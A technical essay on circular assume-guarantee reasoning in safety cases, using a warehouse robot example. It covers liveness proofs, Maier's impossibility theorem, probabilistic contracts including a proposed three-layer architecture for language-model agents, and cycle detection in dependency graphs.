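The induction proof depends on finding the first step at which a claim fails. If *c* never becomes 1, there is no such step. Abadi and Lamport call violations of this kind "sins of omission".

Deadlines turn liveness properties into safety properties, because a missed deadline can be detected at a definite step. They also show that the robots' contracts lack a base case. Suppose the robot in the lift promises to leave by step 100 if the other has left by step 99, and the robot in the bay promises to leave by step 99 if the first has left by step 98. If the promises continue in this way, the chain reaches step 0, where one of the robots must already have left unconditionally. Timepiece requires such deadlines when a user wants to show that a route eventually reaches a router.

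Other methods avoid circular liveness arguments. Misra and colleagues prove liveness with techniques like those for proving that a program terminates, which typically identify a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall for ever. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (Filippidis and Murray, 2018) describes two more. In a method by Amir Pnueli, each step of a liveness proof can use only properties from an earlier stage, and a rule by Eugene Stark covers sets of liveness properties that do not depend on each other in a circle.

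McMillan's rule can handle some circular liveness arguments, because the properties on its list may themselves be about the future. Suppose that the two robots keep returning to the lift and the bay, and that their contracts are as follows:

- Whenever the robot in the bay leaves, the robot in the lift leaves at some later step.
- Whenever the robot in the lift leaves, the robot in the bay leaves at some later step.
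- The robot in the bay leaves at least once, whatever the other robot does.

Let L(t) be the claim that the lift robot leaves at step t or later, and B(t) the same claim about the bay robot. B(0) follows from the unconditional departure. L(t) follows from B(t), since the lift robot leaves after the bay robot does. B(t + 1) follows from L(t), since the bay robot's next departure comes at least one step after the lift robot's. The proof therefore runs from B(0) to L(0), B(1), L(1) and so on. Because each pass around the circle takes at least one step, both robots keep leaving forever. Without the third contract, there is no support for B(0), so the proof cannot begin.

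Filippidis and Murray point out that McMillan's rule needs a model of how the components behave from step to step. An engineer who is still writing the contracts and has no design yet does not have such a model.

The rule in Abadi and Lamport is more limited, because its assumptions can pass on only safety properties. Namjoshi and Trefler give an example in which one process keeps copying a variable *y* into *x*. Another process sets *y* to true again and again, and leaves it true until *x* has become true as well. It follows that *x* is true infinitely often. To prove this separately for the first process, one has to assume that *y* is true infinitely often, which is a liveness property, so the rule cannot be used. (Abadi and Lamport had written that their rule was complete, though they attached no significance to the fact.)

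### Maier's theorem

All the sound circular rules have a side condition, a test that a case must pass before the rule can be applied. In *Reactive Modules*, for example, the waiting relations must not form a cycle. That test excludes the harmless loop of two latches, which raises the question of whether a better side condition could admit every case in which the circular argument leads to a true conclusion.

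Maier proves that it could not, as long as the rule lets engineers examine the components separately. The theorem uses the following definitions:

- A rule is circular if its premises alone, without the side condition, do not imply the conclusion.
- It is sound if the conclusion is true whenever the premises and the side condition are true.
- It is complete if the side condition is true whenever the premises and the conclusion are true.
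- It is compositional if no premise involves both components and the side condition depends only on a fixed, finite set of questions, each about one component at a time.

By the theorem, no circular rule can be sound, complete and compositional in the usual models, where a system is a set of possible behaviours and there are at least two kinds of event.

A small case illustrates the proof. Suppose that the side condition depends on the answers to three yes-or-no questions about each component, and that there are nine possible accidents. Each component prevents all but one of them. An accident can happen in the combined system only if neither component prevents it, so the system is unsafe only if both components fail to prevent the same accident. Let P and Q both be the property that no accident happens. Both premises of the circular rule are then trivially true, as in Maier's counterexample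 to the plain rule.

Three yes-or-no questions have only eight possible sets of answers, so at least two of the nine versions of component A must give the same answers. Suppose these are the version that leaves out accident 4 and the version that leaves out accident 7. If each is combined with the version of component B that leaves out accident 7, the first combination is safe and the second is not. The answers are the same in both cases, so the side condition must either hold for both combinations or fail for both. If it holds for both, the rule is unsound. If it fails for both, the rule is incomplete, because it rejects a case with true premises and a true conclusion. Adding more questions does not help, because there can always be more accidents than sets of answers.

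Sound and complete circular rules exist, but they have to examine the components together. A trivial one uses its own conclusion as its side condition. Maier thinks that designers of automatic tools have good reason to prefer compositional rules, since checking whole systems quickly takes too much computation, but that a complete rule may suit people who write proofs by hand. For a safety case, the theorem means that failing the side condition of a compositional rule does not show that a system is unsafe.

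### A circular rule that is complete in another sense

Namjoshi and Trefler present a sound, compositional circular rule and prove that it is complete. They developed it by examining why McMillan's rule fails on a very simple example.

Two programs pass four tokens round in a circle. Program 1 holds tokens in *l*₁ and *r*₁, and program 2 holds tokens in *l*₂ and *r*₂. At every step, each token moves one position along the cycle *l*₁ → *r*₁ → *l*₂ → *r*₂ → *l*₁. All four positions start full, so they stay full. An engineer wants to prove that *l*₁ and *l*₂ are always full. McMillan's rule allows the engineer to assume, when checking program 1 alone, that *l*₂ was full at earlier steps. But the token that arrives in *l*₁ comes from *r*₂, which neither property covers. The proof works if the engineer adds the claims that *r*₁ and *r*₂ are always full.

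The new rule builds in such auxiliary claims. To prove that G₁ and G₂ always hold, the engineer chooses two further claims, H₁ and H₂, and shows that:

1. In component 1, if G₂ and H₂ held at every earlier step, then H₁ holds now, and G₁ holds now if H₂ does.
2. In component 2, if G₁ and H₁ held at every earlier step, then H₂ holds now, and G₂ holds now if H₁ does.

The soundness proof is again an induction over time. If all four claims held at every earlier step, the two premises imply H₁ and H₂ at the present step, and these imply G₁ and G₂. At the first step there are no earlier steps, so the premises must imply H₁ and H₂ without any assumption. In the token example, H₁ is the claim that *r*₁ is full, and H₂ is the claim that *r*₂ is full.

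Namjoshi and Trefler prove that whenever two components together guarantee G₁ and G₂, there are auxiliary claims that make both premises true. As long as assumptions about the outside world involve only the variables that the components share, the auxiliary claims can be limited to those variables too. However, H₁ in the proof describes everything that component 1 can do as seen from component 2, so the claims may be very long, and a person or a search program still has to find them.

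This result is compatible with Maier's theorem because the two papers define completeness differently. Under Maier's definition, the properties in the premises are already fixed, and the side condition must hold whenever the premises and the conclusion are true. Under Namjoshi and Trefler's definition, only the conclusion is fixed, and the rule is complete if some choice of auxiliary claims makes the premises true. Maier calls the second kind "backward completeness" because it suits someone who starts from the goal and works back to what needs proving.

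In the example of the nine accidents, Maier's side condition has to distinguish the nine versions of component A using a fixed set of questions. Under Namjoshi and Trefler's rule, the engineer can choose a new auxiliary claim for each system, such as "accident 7 does not happen" when component A prevents that accident. Such a claim can contain any amount of information. Maier also shows that, for a rule without auxiliary claims, backward completeness implies completeness in the stricter sense. A compositional circular rule that is sound and backward complete must therefore use auxiliary claims, as Namjoshi and Trefler's rule does.

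### Turning a circular proof into an acyclic one

Namjoshi and Trefler also show how to translate any proof that uses their circular rule into one that uses the acyclic rule, and vice versa. They conclude that circularity is a rather weak notion for this kind of proof.

The engineer removes the circle by using one component's whole conditional guarantee as the intermediate property. For the robot, this is the statement that K lasts at least one step longer than S. The detector guarantees this without assuming anything about the controller, because the statement already covers the case where the robot goes too fast. If the statement is true, the controller guarantees that K and S both hold at every step. This argument follows the acyclic rule, with the induction over time moved into the second premise.

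In the other direction, the engineer uses the intermediate property of an acyclic proof as the first component's auxiliary claim. The second component needs no auxiliary claim, and its premise is then that the goal holds if the intermediate property does.

The robot's safety case can therefore state its argument without a cycle. The top claim, that K and S hold at every step, would rely on four others: the detector's step-by-step certificate, the controller's step-by-step certificate, the check at the start, and the claim that at least one of the two components responds only to earlier steps. Each of these needs its own evidence. If the evidence for the start or the delay is missing, K and S are again supported only by each other.

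## Mutual support when guarantees are only probable

So far, the warehouse robot's suppliers have guaranteed that K and S always hold when the assumptions are met. Nobody can give such a guarantee for a neural network. The supplier of a learned detector can usually report only how often the detector succeeded in tests, such as in 99 out of 100 approaches to an obstacle at 2 m/s or less.

### Two high conditional probabilities

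Suppose the robot approaches obstacles 1,000 times, with these results:

| Result | Approaches | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| K and S both hold | 99 | 0.099 |
| Only K holds | 1 | 0.001 |
| Only S holds | 1 | 0.001 |
| Neither holds | 899 | 0.899 |

S holds in 100 approaches, and K also holds in 99 of those, so the probability of K given S is 0.99. By the same count, the probability of S given K is 0.99. But the unconditional probability of each claim is only 0.10. In about nine out of ten approaches, the robot is too fast and the report is late, even though both suppliers' figures are correct.

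The two figures of 0.99 imply that K and S are equally probable, because the approaches in which both hold make up 99% of those in which K holds and 99% of those in which S holds. That shared probability could be anything from just above 0 to about 0.99.

To rule out the results in the table, the engineers need the probability of one claim on its own. If ceiling cameras show that S holds in at least 95% of approaches, both claims hold in at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. The probability of K when S is false would also help. In the table it is 1 in 900. If the detector instead reported on time in half of the approaches that were too fast, the probability of S given K could be 0.99 only if such approaches were rare, and the probability of S would be about 0.98. To measure how often the detector reports on time in these approaches, the supplier would have to test it above 2 m/s, which its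 certificate does not require.

Some ways of scoring a contract make the problem even harder to see. *ScenicProver* (2025), which presents a framework for verifying systems with learned components, scores a contract by the probability that a run satisfies "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee". "If S, then K" is false in only one of the 1,000 approaches, so the detector's contract would score 0.999, and so would the controller's. The 899 dangerous approaches count as successes because neither assumption held in them.

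### Induction with a chance of failure at each step

The induction over time also has a probabilistic form. Call the past good at step t if K and S held at every earlier step, and suppose that:

- given a good past, K(t) fails with probability at most ε;
- given a good past, S(t) fails with probability at most ε.

Any run with a failure has a first step at which something fails. For that to be step t, the past must be good and at least one of the two claims must then fail, which has a probability of at most 2ε. Adding this up over T steps gives a probability of at most 2εT that anything fails, so

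P(K and S hold through T steps) ≥ 1 − 2εT

With ε = 10⁻⁵ and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.8. (Multiplying the chances of getting through each step gives (1 − 2ε)ᵀ, which is slightly better at about 0.82.)

At ten steps a second, 10,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. The bound falls to 0.28 after an hour of driving and to zero after 83 minutes. To keep the bound at 0.99 for an hour, ε would have to be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, or one failure of each component in 200 hours. Even if the steps were independent, engineers would need about 600 hours of testing without a failure to establish that rate with 95% confidence.

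The bound holds whether or not the components fail independently. Like the induction without probabilities, it requires both claims to hold at the start and at least one component to respond only to earlier steps. If there is some chance that either claim fails at the start, the engineers have to subtract that chance from the bound.

The most demanding condition is that ε must hold in the situations the other component produces. Suppose the detector never fails while the robot drives straight, but fails at one step in 1,000 while it turns. On the supplier's test route the robot turned 1% of the time, so the overall failure rate was 10⁻⁵. The installed controller turns half the time, which raises the rate 50-fold to 5 × 10⁻⁴ and makes the bound for 10,000 steps worthless. The controller still satisfies the detector's assumption, because it never exceeded 2 m/s.

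The supplier could instead establish one value of ε that covers every possible past in which S held. Any controller that meets S could then use this value, but it would be the worst case, 10⁻³, and the bound would reach zero in less than two minutes. Measuring ε with the real controller would give a better figure, but only for that controller, so the engineers would have to repeat the measurement whenever somebody changed the controller.

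### Estimates that change when engineers use them

Such measurements can become circular. Conformal prediction uses a sample of a predictor's past errors to calculate a margin large enough to cover the next error with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It requires the sample and the new case to be exchangeable, which means roughly that they arise under the same conditions. But a robot that leaves a wider margin around people moves differently, so the people respond differently and the errors in predicting their movements change. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this as a circular dependency between the robot's control policy and its environment.

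Suppose robots that keep a margin of 0.20 m have prediction errors of up to 0.30 m in 95% of cases, so the margin is too small. Suppose also that each extra centimetre of margin increases the errors by at most half a centimetre. A margin of 0.40 m is then enough, because the extra 0.20 m increases the errors by at most 0.10 m, to 0.40 m. If each extra centimetre could increase the errors by a full centimetre, they could still exceed the margin by 0.10 m however wide it became.

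The half-centimetre limit makes the calculation possible, so it needs independent evidence, such as a study of how people react to the robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments* uses a limit of this kind. In each round, its method calculates a margin from data collected under the current policy, then adjusts that margin for the largest effect the planned policy update could have.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks instead for a margin at which the other agents' behaviour stops shifting, so that the guarantee holds from then on. The rounds before that point may be less safe. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that earlier work on repeated calibration proves that the process settles if each round's effect shrinks enough, but not that the margin is wide enough after every update. Another method adjusts the margins while the system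 runs, but guarantees the error rate only as a long-run average.

### Circular rules for probabilistic automata

*Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013) develops assume-guarantee rules for components modelled as probabilistic automata. In each state of such a model, one or more actions are possible, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A strategy is a rule for choosing the actions. It may choose at random, and its choices may depend on everything that has happened so far.

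Under these rules, a component meets its contract if every strategy that gives the assumption its required probability also gives the guarantee its required probability. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) gives the example of a broadcast channel that transmits a message with probability at least 0.8, provided that the probability of a collision is below 0.1. This assumption concerns how often collisions happen across all runs, whereas the conditional probabilities in the table concern only the runs in which the assumption held.

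The circular rule has three premises:

1. Component 1 guarantees A₂, provided that A₁ holds.
2. Component 2 guarantees G, provided that A₂ holds.
3. Component 2 guarantees A₁ without any assumption.

It follows that the two components together guarantee G. Each of A₁, A₂ and G includes a required probability.

Suppose the robot's controller now keeps to 2 m/s everywhere, but shares a computer with the detector and needs enough processing time to send its commands. Component 1 is the controller and component 2 is the detector. A₁ is the claim that the detector never uses more than its share of processing time, A₂ is S, and G is K. The premises might then be:

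1. If the detector stays within its share with probability at least 0.999, S holds with probability at least 0.99.
2. If S holds with probability at least 0.99, K holds with probability at least 0.97.
3. The detector stays within its share with probability at least 0.999, however fast the robot moves.

The components rely on each other, but the claims form a chain from A₁ to A₂ to G. The third premise gives the chain a starting point, which the argument for the original robot lacks.

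All three premises must hold for every strategy. The first two must also hold for strategies that stop partway, because a component may have to wait for an action that the other never takes. These requirements solve the problem of the test route because any strategy of the combined system has a matching strategy for each component alone, which gives the same probabilities to the events that component takes part in. A premise that holds for every strategy therefore covers whatever the other component does. However, engineers have to check the premises on a model, and the model's probabilities must be right.

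For a learned component, the probabilities are rarely known exactly. The 2025 paper by Mertens and colleagues allows these probabilities to depend on unknown parameters, such as the chance that a sensor misreads a sign. Each premise must hold for every value in some range, and the conclusion holds only where the ranges for all three premises overlap. If the premises hold for misreading rates up to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the system's guarantee holds for rates up to 0.1. Mertens and colleagues proved the rules but left an implementation and case studies to future work.

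A parameter has one value throughout a run, but a detector's error rate may change with the light. In *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026) therefore give each step a set of possible probabilities, from which an imaginary opponent called "nature" chooses. They found that even the acyclic rule can fail in this setting.

One of their counterexamples can be restated with a detector that misreads a sign with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. An accident requires a misreading followed by a correct reading. If an engineer studies the detector alone and assumes that the unknown probability *q* is the same for both readings, the accident has probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 0.25. In the combined system, the other component may change state between readings, for example by turning on its headlights. The probability of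 a misreading could then be 0.9 the first time and 0.1 the second, giving an accident probability of 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81.

Mertens and colleagues recover both the acyclic and the circular rule for safety properties under two conditions. Nature's choices must be allowed to depend on the whole history, and each set of probabilities must include every mixture of its members, so a set containing 0.1 and 0.9 also contains everything in between. The premises must then hold for every strategy and every choice by nature. The rules can still fail if a tool simplifies the combined model to the highest and lowest probability of each outcome, because this admits combinations that the two components could never produce.

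### Three layers of contracts for a language-model agent

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose probabilistic contracts for agents controlled by a large language model. Their position paper, from May 2026, contains no experiments. Its running example is a robot in a care home that a caregiver asks to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. The language model writes a plan, which passes through three layers of checks:

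| Layer | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request comes from an authorised person | The plan follows the request, the rules and ethical limits |
| Operational | The User layer's guarantee | The robot stays in conditions it is certified for, at or below a speed limit |
| Functional | The Operational layer's guarantee | No collisions, limited force, and corrective action or a safe stop after any violation |

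Bensalem and colleagues argue that an agent needs all three stages because the necessary information arrives at different times. The system must check the plan against the caregiver's intent before the robot acts. It can check the state of the corridor only after the sensors have observed it, and the robot's motion only while the robot is moving. They conclude that any design with fewer stages either omits a check or hides the three stages inside one component.

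This is a good argument for performing the checks in that order. It is a weaker argument for three separate layers, because it counts a single component that performs all three checks correctly as a hidden three-layer design. No working design could then be a counterexample. Bensalem and colleagues reply that hidden stages are harder to audit, so separate layers do have a practical advantage.

If U, O and F are the three layers' guarantees, the probability that all of them hold is

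P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

This is the chain rule of probability, which does not require the layers to fail independently. Its first factor is an unconditional probability, which the two certificates in the robot example lacked. Bensalem and colleagues multiply illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96 to get 0.857.

Their other calculations for the same example disagree with this result. A second formula, also described as exact, gives 0.826. The results differ because the second formula is based on any two layers failing together 2% of the time, which would make the probability of O given U about 0.916 instead of 0.94. A third formula, presented as a lower bound, gives 0.830, which is above the supposedly exact 0.826. Because it leaves out the correction for all three layers failing at once, it is actually an upper bound, and a developer who used it as a minimum would overstate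 the system's safety.

The proposal treats the language model as a fixed black box. If the developer replaces the model, the contracts stay the same but all the probabilities must be re-estimated from new runs. Estimation is difficult even with a fixed model, because each step depends on the text before it, so the steps are not independent samples. If several layers use the same language model, one fault can also affect them all. Bensalem and colleagues survey statistical methods that deal with parts of this problem and conclude that none deals with all of it. They describe their formulas as a target for certification that is not yet ready for use.

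For gradual changes in behaviour, they suggest "robust" contracts, in which a small violation of an assumption weakens the guarantee by no more than a proportional amount. This requires a way to measure how much two plans differ in meaning, which they say does not yet exist for language models. They say sustained change would still require new estimates.

As drawn, the contracts form a chain, but information also travels back up the chain. When the robot finds rearranged furniture in one room, the Functional layer reports the obstacle to the Operational layer, and the User layer may produce a new plan. Each new plan relies only on reports made under earlier plans, so the argument is not circular, and the induction over time applies with plans in place of steps. If each of the three layers fails with probability at most ε per plan, given that nothing has failed before, all *n* plans succeed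 with probability at least 1 − 3ε*n*. The paper's formulas cover only one plan.

The speed limit is a more serious problem. The Operational layer guarantees that the robot stays at or below the limit, and the Functional layer assumes this when it guarantees no collisions. But the Functional layer sends the motor commands, so it determines whether its own assumption is true. If the evidence for the Operational guarantee is that the Functional layer works correctly, the two layers support each other as K and S did.

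Rewording the contracts would remove this cycle. The Operational layer could guarantee only that it sets a suitable limit, and the Functional layer could guarantee both that it obeys the limit and that it avoids collisions when the limit is suitable. The design already passes the limit down to the Functional layer, so it would not have to change. The guarantee that the robot stays in certified conditions needs a similar change, because the Functional layer also determines where the robot goes.

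## Finding cycles in a dependency graph

### The standard check

Software can find cycles among the dependencies that engineers have recorded, usually by computing the strongly connected components of the dependency graph. A strongly connected component is a maximal set of nodes in which every node can be reached from every other by following arrows. Any such set with two or more nodes contains a cycle.

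Suppose the warehouse robot also has a monitor, which stops the robot if the detector's reports contradict each other, and an alert, which tells staff that the monitor has stopped it. The safety case makes one claim about each of these four components and cites two items of evidence:

- The detector's claim, K, relies on the controller's claim and on a test report.
- The controller's claim, S, relies on the detector's claim and on a map of the warehouse.
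- The monitor's claim relies on the detector's claim.
- The alert's claim relies on the monitor's claim.

```
alert ---> monitor ---> detector <---> controller
                           |               |
                           v               v
                      test report         map
```

In 1972, Robert Tarjan published the best-known algorithm for finding groups. It follows arrows as far as they lead before turning back, and numbers the nodes in the order it reaches them. It also keeps a list of the nodes not yet in a group. For each node, it records the lowest number on that list that the node's arrows lead back to, directly or through later nodes. If it has followed all of a node's arrows and found no way back to a lower number on the list, it forms a group of that node and every later node still on the list.

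A search starting at the alert numbers the alert 1, the monitor 2, the detector 3 and the controller 4. One of the controller's arrows leads back to the detector, so the controller's lowest number is 3. Its other arrow leads to the map, number 5, which has no outgoing arrows and forms a group by itself. The search then returns to the detector and follows its arrow to the test report, number 6, which also forms a group by itself. Nothing leads from the detector to a number lower than its own, so the detector closes a group made up of itself and the controller, the only later node still on the list.

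| Node | Number | Lowest number it leads back to | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1 | 1 | Alert |
| Monitor | 2 | 2 | Monitor |
| Detector | 3 | 3 | Detector and controller |
| Controller | 4 | 3 | Detector and controller |
| Map | 5 | 5 | Map |
| Test report | 6 | 6 | Test report |

The search visits each node once and follows each arrow once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Listing every cycle could take far longer. Ten claims that all rely on each other form a single group, but they contain 1,112,073 different cycles. A claim that relies directly on itself needs a separate test, because it forms a cycle but may be alone in its group.

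The algorithm closes each group only after all the groups it relies on, so a reviewer can work through the groups in that order, starting with the map and the test report. The monitor and the alert come last. They are outside the cycle but rely on it, so a cycle of two claims leaves all four components' claims without support.

The plain graph does not show whether the cycle does any harm, because it omits whether K needs both the test report and S. If K needs both, the cycle leaves it unsupported, but if the report establishes K by itself, the detector's arrow to the controller is unnecessary. The GSN standard from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group treats all the arrows from a goal to its support as one indivisible combination, even if they belong to separate lines of argument. In a GSN diagram, K therefore remains unsupported despite the test report. For notations that allow alternative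 lines of support, software can determine whether K is supported by computing the least solution.

### Components, claims and false alarms

The choice of nodes determines which cycles the check reports. If each component is a single node, the check can report a cycle even when the claims don't form one. This would happen for the robot whose controller always keeps to 2 m/s but shares a computer with the detector. The two components rely on each other, but their claims don't form a cycle, because the detector's claim K relies on the controller's claim S, S relies on the claim that the detector's use of processing time is limited, and that claim relies on a measurement.

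Such false alarms are likely in GSN's "architecture view", which shows only modules and merges all the links between two modules into a single line that may have an arrowhead at each end. A line with two arrowheads is a reason to check the goals for a circular argument, but it does not prove that there is one.

A component-level check can also miss a cycle among claims about a single component, because one node replaces all of those claims. Every other cycle of claims passes through at least two components, which puts those components in the same group. Engineers can therefore find every recorded cycle by checking the components first, and then checking the claims inside each group of components and inside each component that is alone in its group.

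The claim-level check requires knowing which of a module's offered claims rely on which of its borrowed ones. To protect trade secrets, a supplier may hide the argument that shows this. Assuming that every offered claim relies on every borrowed one would bring back the false alarms. It is better for the integrator to ask the supplier for a table of the actual dependencies, which reveals little about the argument itself.

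Splitting a component into several claims removes a cycle only if the evidence can be split too. Suppose the detector needs more processing time at higher speeds, and the engineers measured that time only at speeds up to 2 m/s. The claim about processing time then relies on S, which relies on that same claim, so the cycle remains.

### Methods that forbid cycles

Some methods of writing contracts require the graph to be acyclic. In *Conditions of contracts for separating responsibilities in heterogeneous systems*, Westman and Nyberg (2017) propose such a method for systems that combine software with mechanical and electrical parts. The nodes of their graph, which they call a composition structure, are the assumptions and guarantees in the contracts for the whole system and its parts.

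Their example is a gauge for the level of liquid in a tank. A float moves the slider of a potentiometer (a variable resistor), a battery supplies the potentiometer with 5 V, and a meter converts the voltage at the slider into a reading. The contracts are as follows:

- The battery guarantees 5 V.
- The potentiometer assumes 5 V and a slider position that matches the level in the tank. It guarantees a slider voltage that corresponds to the level.
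- The meter assumes this voltage and guarantees a correct reading.
- The electrical system as a whole assumes only that the slider position matches the level, and guarantees a correct reading.

Every chain of dependencies ends at either the battery's guarantee or the system's assumption about its surroundings. Westman and Nyberg prove that the system meets its contract if all its parts meet theirs, every arrow in the acyclic graph is correct, and the contracts satisfy some further conditions. They acknowledge that assumptions about timing or computation can also prevent circular reasoning.

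Engineers at Scania, a Swedish manufacturer of heavy trucks, tried a similar structure on real requirements. One of their examples was the fuel display, which matters for safety because a truck that runs out of fuel loses its power steering. The display must never show more fuel than the tank contains. It receives an estimate from another computer, which combines the position of a float in the tank with the engine's rate of fuel use.

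Engineers wrote the requirements as ordinary sentences with links between them, and a specification tool checked the links as they wrote. The tool rejected links that created a cycle, but only warned about links that broke other rules. It could detect cycles without interpreting the sentences, because cycles depend only on the links. It read the truck's architecture from source code and production databases, since the existing architecture documents contained errors and did not match the trucks. The trial showed that such a tool can work with a manufacturer's existing software, but did not measure whether engineers wrote better requirements with it.

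GSN also forbids cycles of both support and context, so a goal may not provide its own context, even indirectly. Software that checks a GSN argument therefore has to follow both kinds of arrow. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group suggests that tools could automate such structural checks. But the notation is informal and its rules for modules are ambiguous in places, so toolmakers have had to decide for themselves what counts as a well-formed modular argument.

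*OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) translates the GSN standard into a form that software can query, with 468 statements about the notation and 58 rules of inference. An auditor of a language model's safety case can use it to find all the evidence beneath the goal "Attack Resistance", or every goal that a newly discovered jailbreak affects. These queries follow support arrows through any number of steps. An auditor could use the same kind of query to look for goals that lead back to themselves, but none of the 15 questions that guided the design is about circular support.

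Without that query, a cycle could go unnoticed. A search for the evidence beneath the alert's claim would return the test report and the map, and the claim would look well supported. OntoGSN's treatment of validity has a similar weakness. If somebody marks an element invalid, the rules can mark related elements invalid too, but validity does not spread automatically. This resembles the greatest solution in that if an engineer marks K and S as valid, they remain valid until somebody finds a fault in something they rely on.

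### A test that allows some cycles

Forbidding every cycle also rules out sound arguments, such as the tested governor argument, where arrows still run both ways between K and S. *Circular (Yet Sound) Proofs* (Atserias and Lauria, 2018) presents a test that accepts such a proof as it stands.

The test gives each step of inference a positive number, its weight. We can think of the weight as the number of copies of the conclusion that the step produces. To produce them, it uses up the same number of copies of each premise. A claim's balance is the number of copies that the steps produce minus the number that they use. A circular proof passes if some choice of weights meets two conditions:

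- Only the hypotheses have a negative balance.
- The claim to be proved has a positive balance.

In the robot's original argument, let the step from S to K have weight *x* and the step from K to S have weight *y*. The certificates are hypotheses, so they may have negative balances. K's balance is *x* − *y*, and S's is *y* − *x*. If K's balance is positive, S's is negative, which is not allowed because S is not a hypothesis. No choice of weights works, so the argument fails.

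The governor adds a third step, from its test to S, with weight *z*, so the balance of S becomes *y* + *z* − *x*. With *x* = 2, *y* = 1 and *z* = 1, K has a balance of 1 and S has a balance of 0, so the argument passes even though it still contains the cycle.

To see why the test is sound, suppose that all the hypotheses are true but K is false. The step that produced K is valid, so it must have a false premise, and this can only be S. We cancel one copy of that step, which leaves a spare copy of S. Some other step must have produced this copy, again from a false premise. If that premise is K, we cancel one copy of the step from K to S and continue from K. Each cancellation reduces the total weight, which started at 4, so we cannot go round the cycle forever. We must eventually reach the governor's test and conclude that it is false, which contradicts the supposition that all the hypotheses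 are true.

A computer can use linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to find suitable weights or show that none exist. The time this takes grows at most polynomially with the length of the proof.

For the simple "if … then" steps in the robot's argument, the test accepts only claims in the least solution, because the test is sound and the least solution makes all the hypotheses true. Cycles therefore do not let engineers prove anything new. Atserias and Lauria reach a similar result for Frege systems, which use the rules of inference found in logic textbooks. Any circular Frege proof has an equivalent without cycles that is at most polynomially longer.

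Cycles can shorten proofs in weaker systems such as Resolution, which works only with statements of the form "at least one of these is true". The pigeonhole principle is that *n* + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. Ordinary Resolution proofs of it grow exponentially with *n*, but Atserias and Lauria give circular proofs that grow only polynomially.

For a safety case, the main benefit of the weight test is convenience, because engineers can add evidence without redrawing the argument. Forbidding cycles lets a human reviewer trace every claim to its evidence without calculating weights. The weight test also requires every step to be strictly valid, but most safety arguments contain steps that only make their conclusions probable. It also does not recognise induction over time. If the certificates hold step by step but the graph has only one node for K and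 one for S, the weights fail as they did for the original argument.

### Repairing a cycle

Once the check has found a cyclic group, engineers have four main ways to repair it:

| Repair | Example for the robot | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Find independent evidence | Fit a speed governor and test it | S relies on the governor test instead of K |
| Weaken an assumption | Have the controller keep to 2 m/s everywhere | S no longer relies on K |
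| Index the claims by time | Obtain step-by-step certificates and check the start | K and S at each step rely on earlier steps |
| Analyse the group jointly | Test the real detector with the real controller | One node replaces K and S |

Adding independent evidence usually requires the least change to the argument, but that evidence must not rest on any claim in the cycle. If the engineers used the detector's log to measure the robot's speed during the governor test, the test relies on the detector, and the repair has only made the cycle longer. They should check for cycles again after every repair.

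Weakening an assumption often reduces performance, and here it makes the robot slow even in empty aisles. The choice of which assumption to weaken also matters. The engineers could instead have the detector retested at speeds up to 4 m/s, the robot's top speed, so that K would no longer depend on S. But the detector's guarantee would then be too weak to be useful, because at that speed its reports arrive far too late for the robot to stop.

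Indexing by time needs no new hardware, but both suppliers have to provide the stricter step-by-step certificates, and the conditions for induction over time must hold.

Joint analysis is the most general repair because it can succeed even if the argument does not divide neatly between the components. It can also reveal faults that tests against idealised components miss, as with the simulated robot that stopped short of its dock. However, engineers must repeat the analysis whenever either component changes. The groups reduce this work by showing which claims need joint analysis. In the graph of six nodes, only K and S do, so the arguments for the monitor and the alert can stay separate.

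In a large group, engineers also have to choose where to break the cycles, as do analysts who find loops in the fault trees of nuclear plants. Finding the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles is an NP-hard problem, so no known method is fast for every graph. The smallest set is also rarely the one engineers want, because replacing two arrows with cheap tests is better than replacing one with a new braking system. If they delete an arrow without replacing it, the graph passes the check but the claim loses part of its support.

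### What an acyclic graph can hide

The check can find a cycle only if somebody has recorded all the dependencies in it. Suppose the warehouse map came from an earlier drive in which the robot marked an obstacle wherever the detector reported one. The map then relies on the detector, and the graph should have an arrow from the map to K. With that arrow, the map's lowest number in Tarjan's algorithm falls from 5 to 3, and the cyclic group grows to include the map, which had looked like evidence for the controller.

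Basic GSN cannot show this arrow because its rules do not allow a support arrow to start at an item of evidence. An author can use an extension of the notation to attach a separate argument for trusting the evidence, and that argument could cite K. Software that follows only the ordinary support arrows would miss the cycle.

GSN also has a symbol for assumptions, which the standard defines as statements the author deliberately left unsupported. If the detector's supplier draws S as an assumption and the controller's supplier does the same with K, the combined diagram has no cycle and passes the check, even though the robot is no safer. The structure in the Scania trial prevents this by requiring every assumption to be either another element's guarantee or an assumption about the surroundings of a larger system. Language-model agents pose a harder problem because they may not decide which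 other agents to rely on until they are running.

An argument can be bad even when its dependency graph is complete and has no cycles. Westman and Nyberg show this with a modified version of their gauge. The battery's new contract guarantees nothing, and the contract for the whole electrical system now assumes that the battery supplies 5 V. The graph is still acyclic and every arrow is still correct, but a battery can meet its contract while supplying the wrong voltage, and the gauge can then give a wrong reading. The mistake is that the system's contract assumes something about the system's internal wiring, which its surroundings cannot control. One of the further conditions in their theorem excludes such contracts by preventing the system's assumptions and guarantee from referring to its internal variables.

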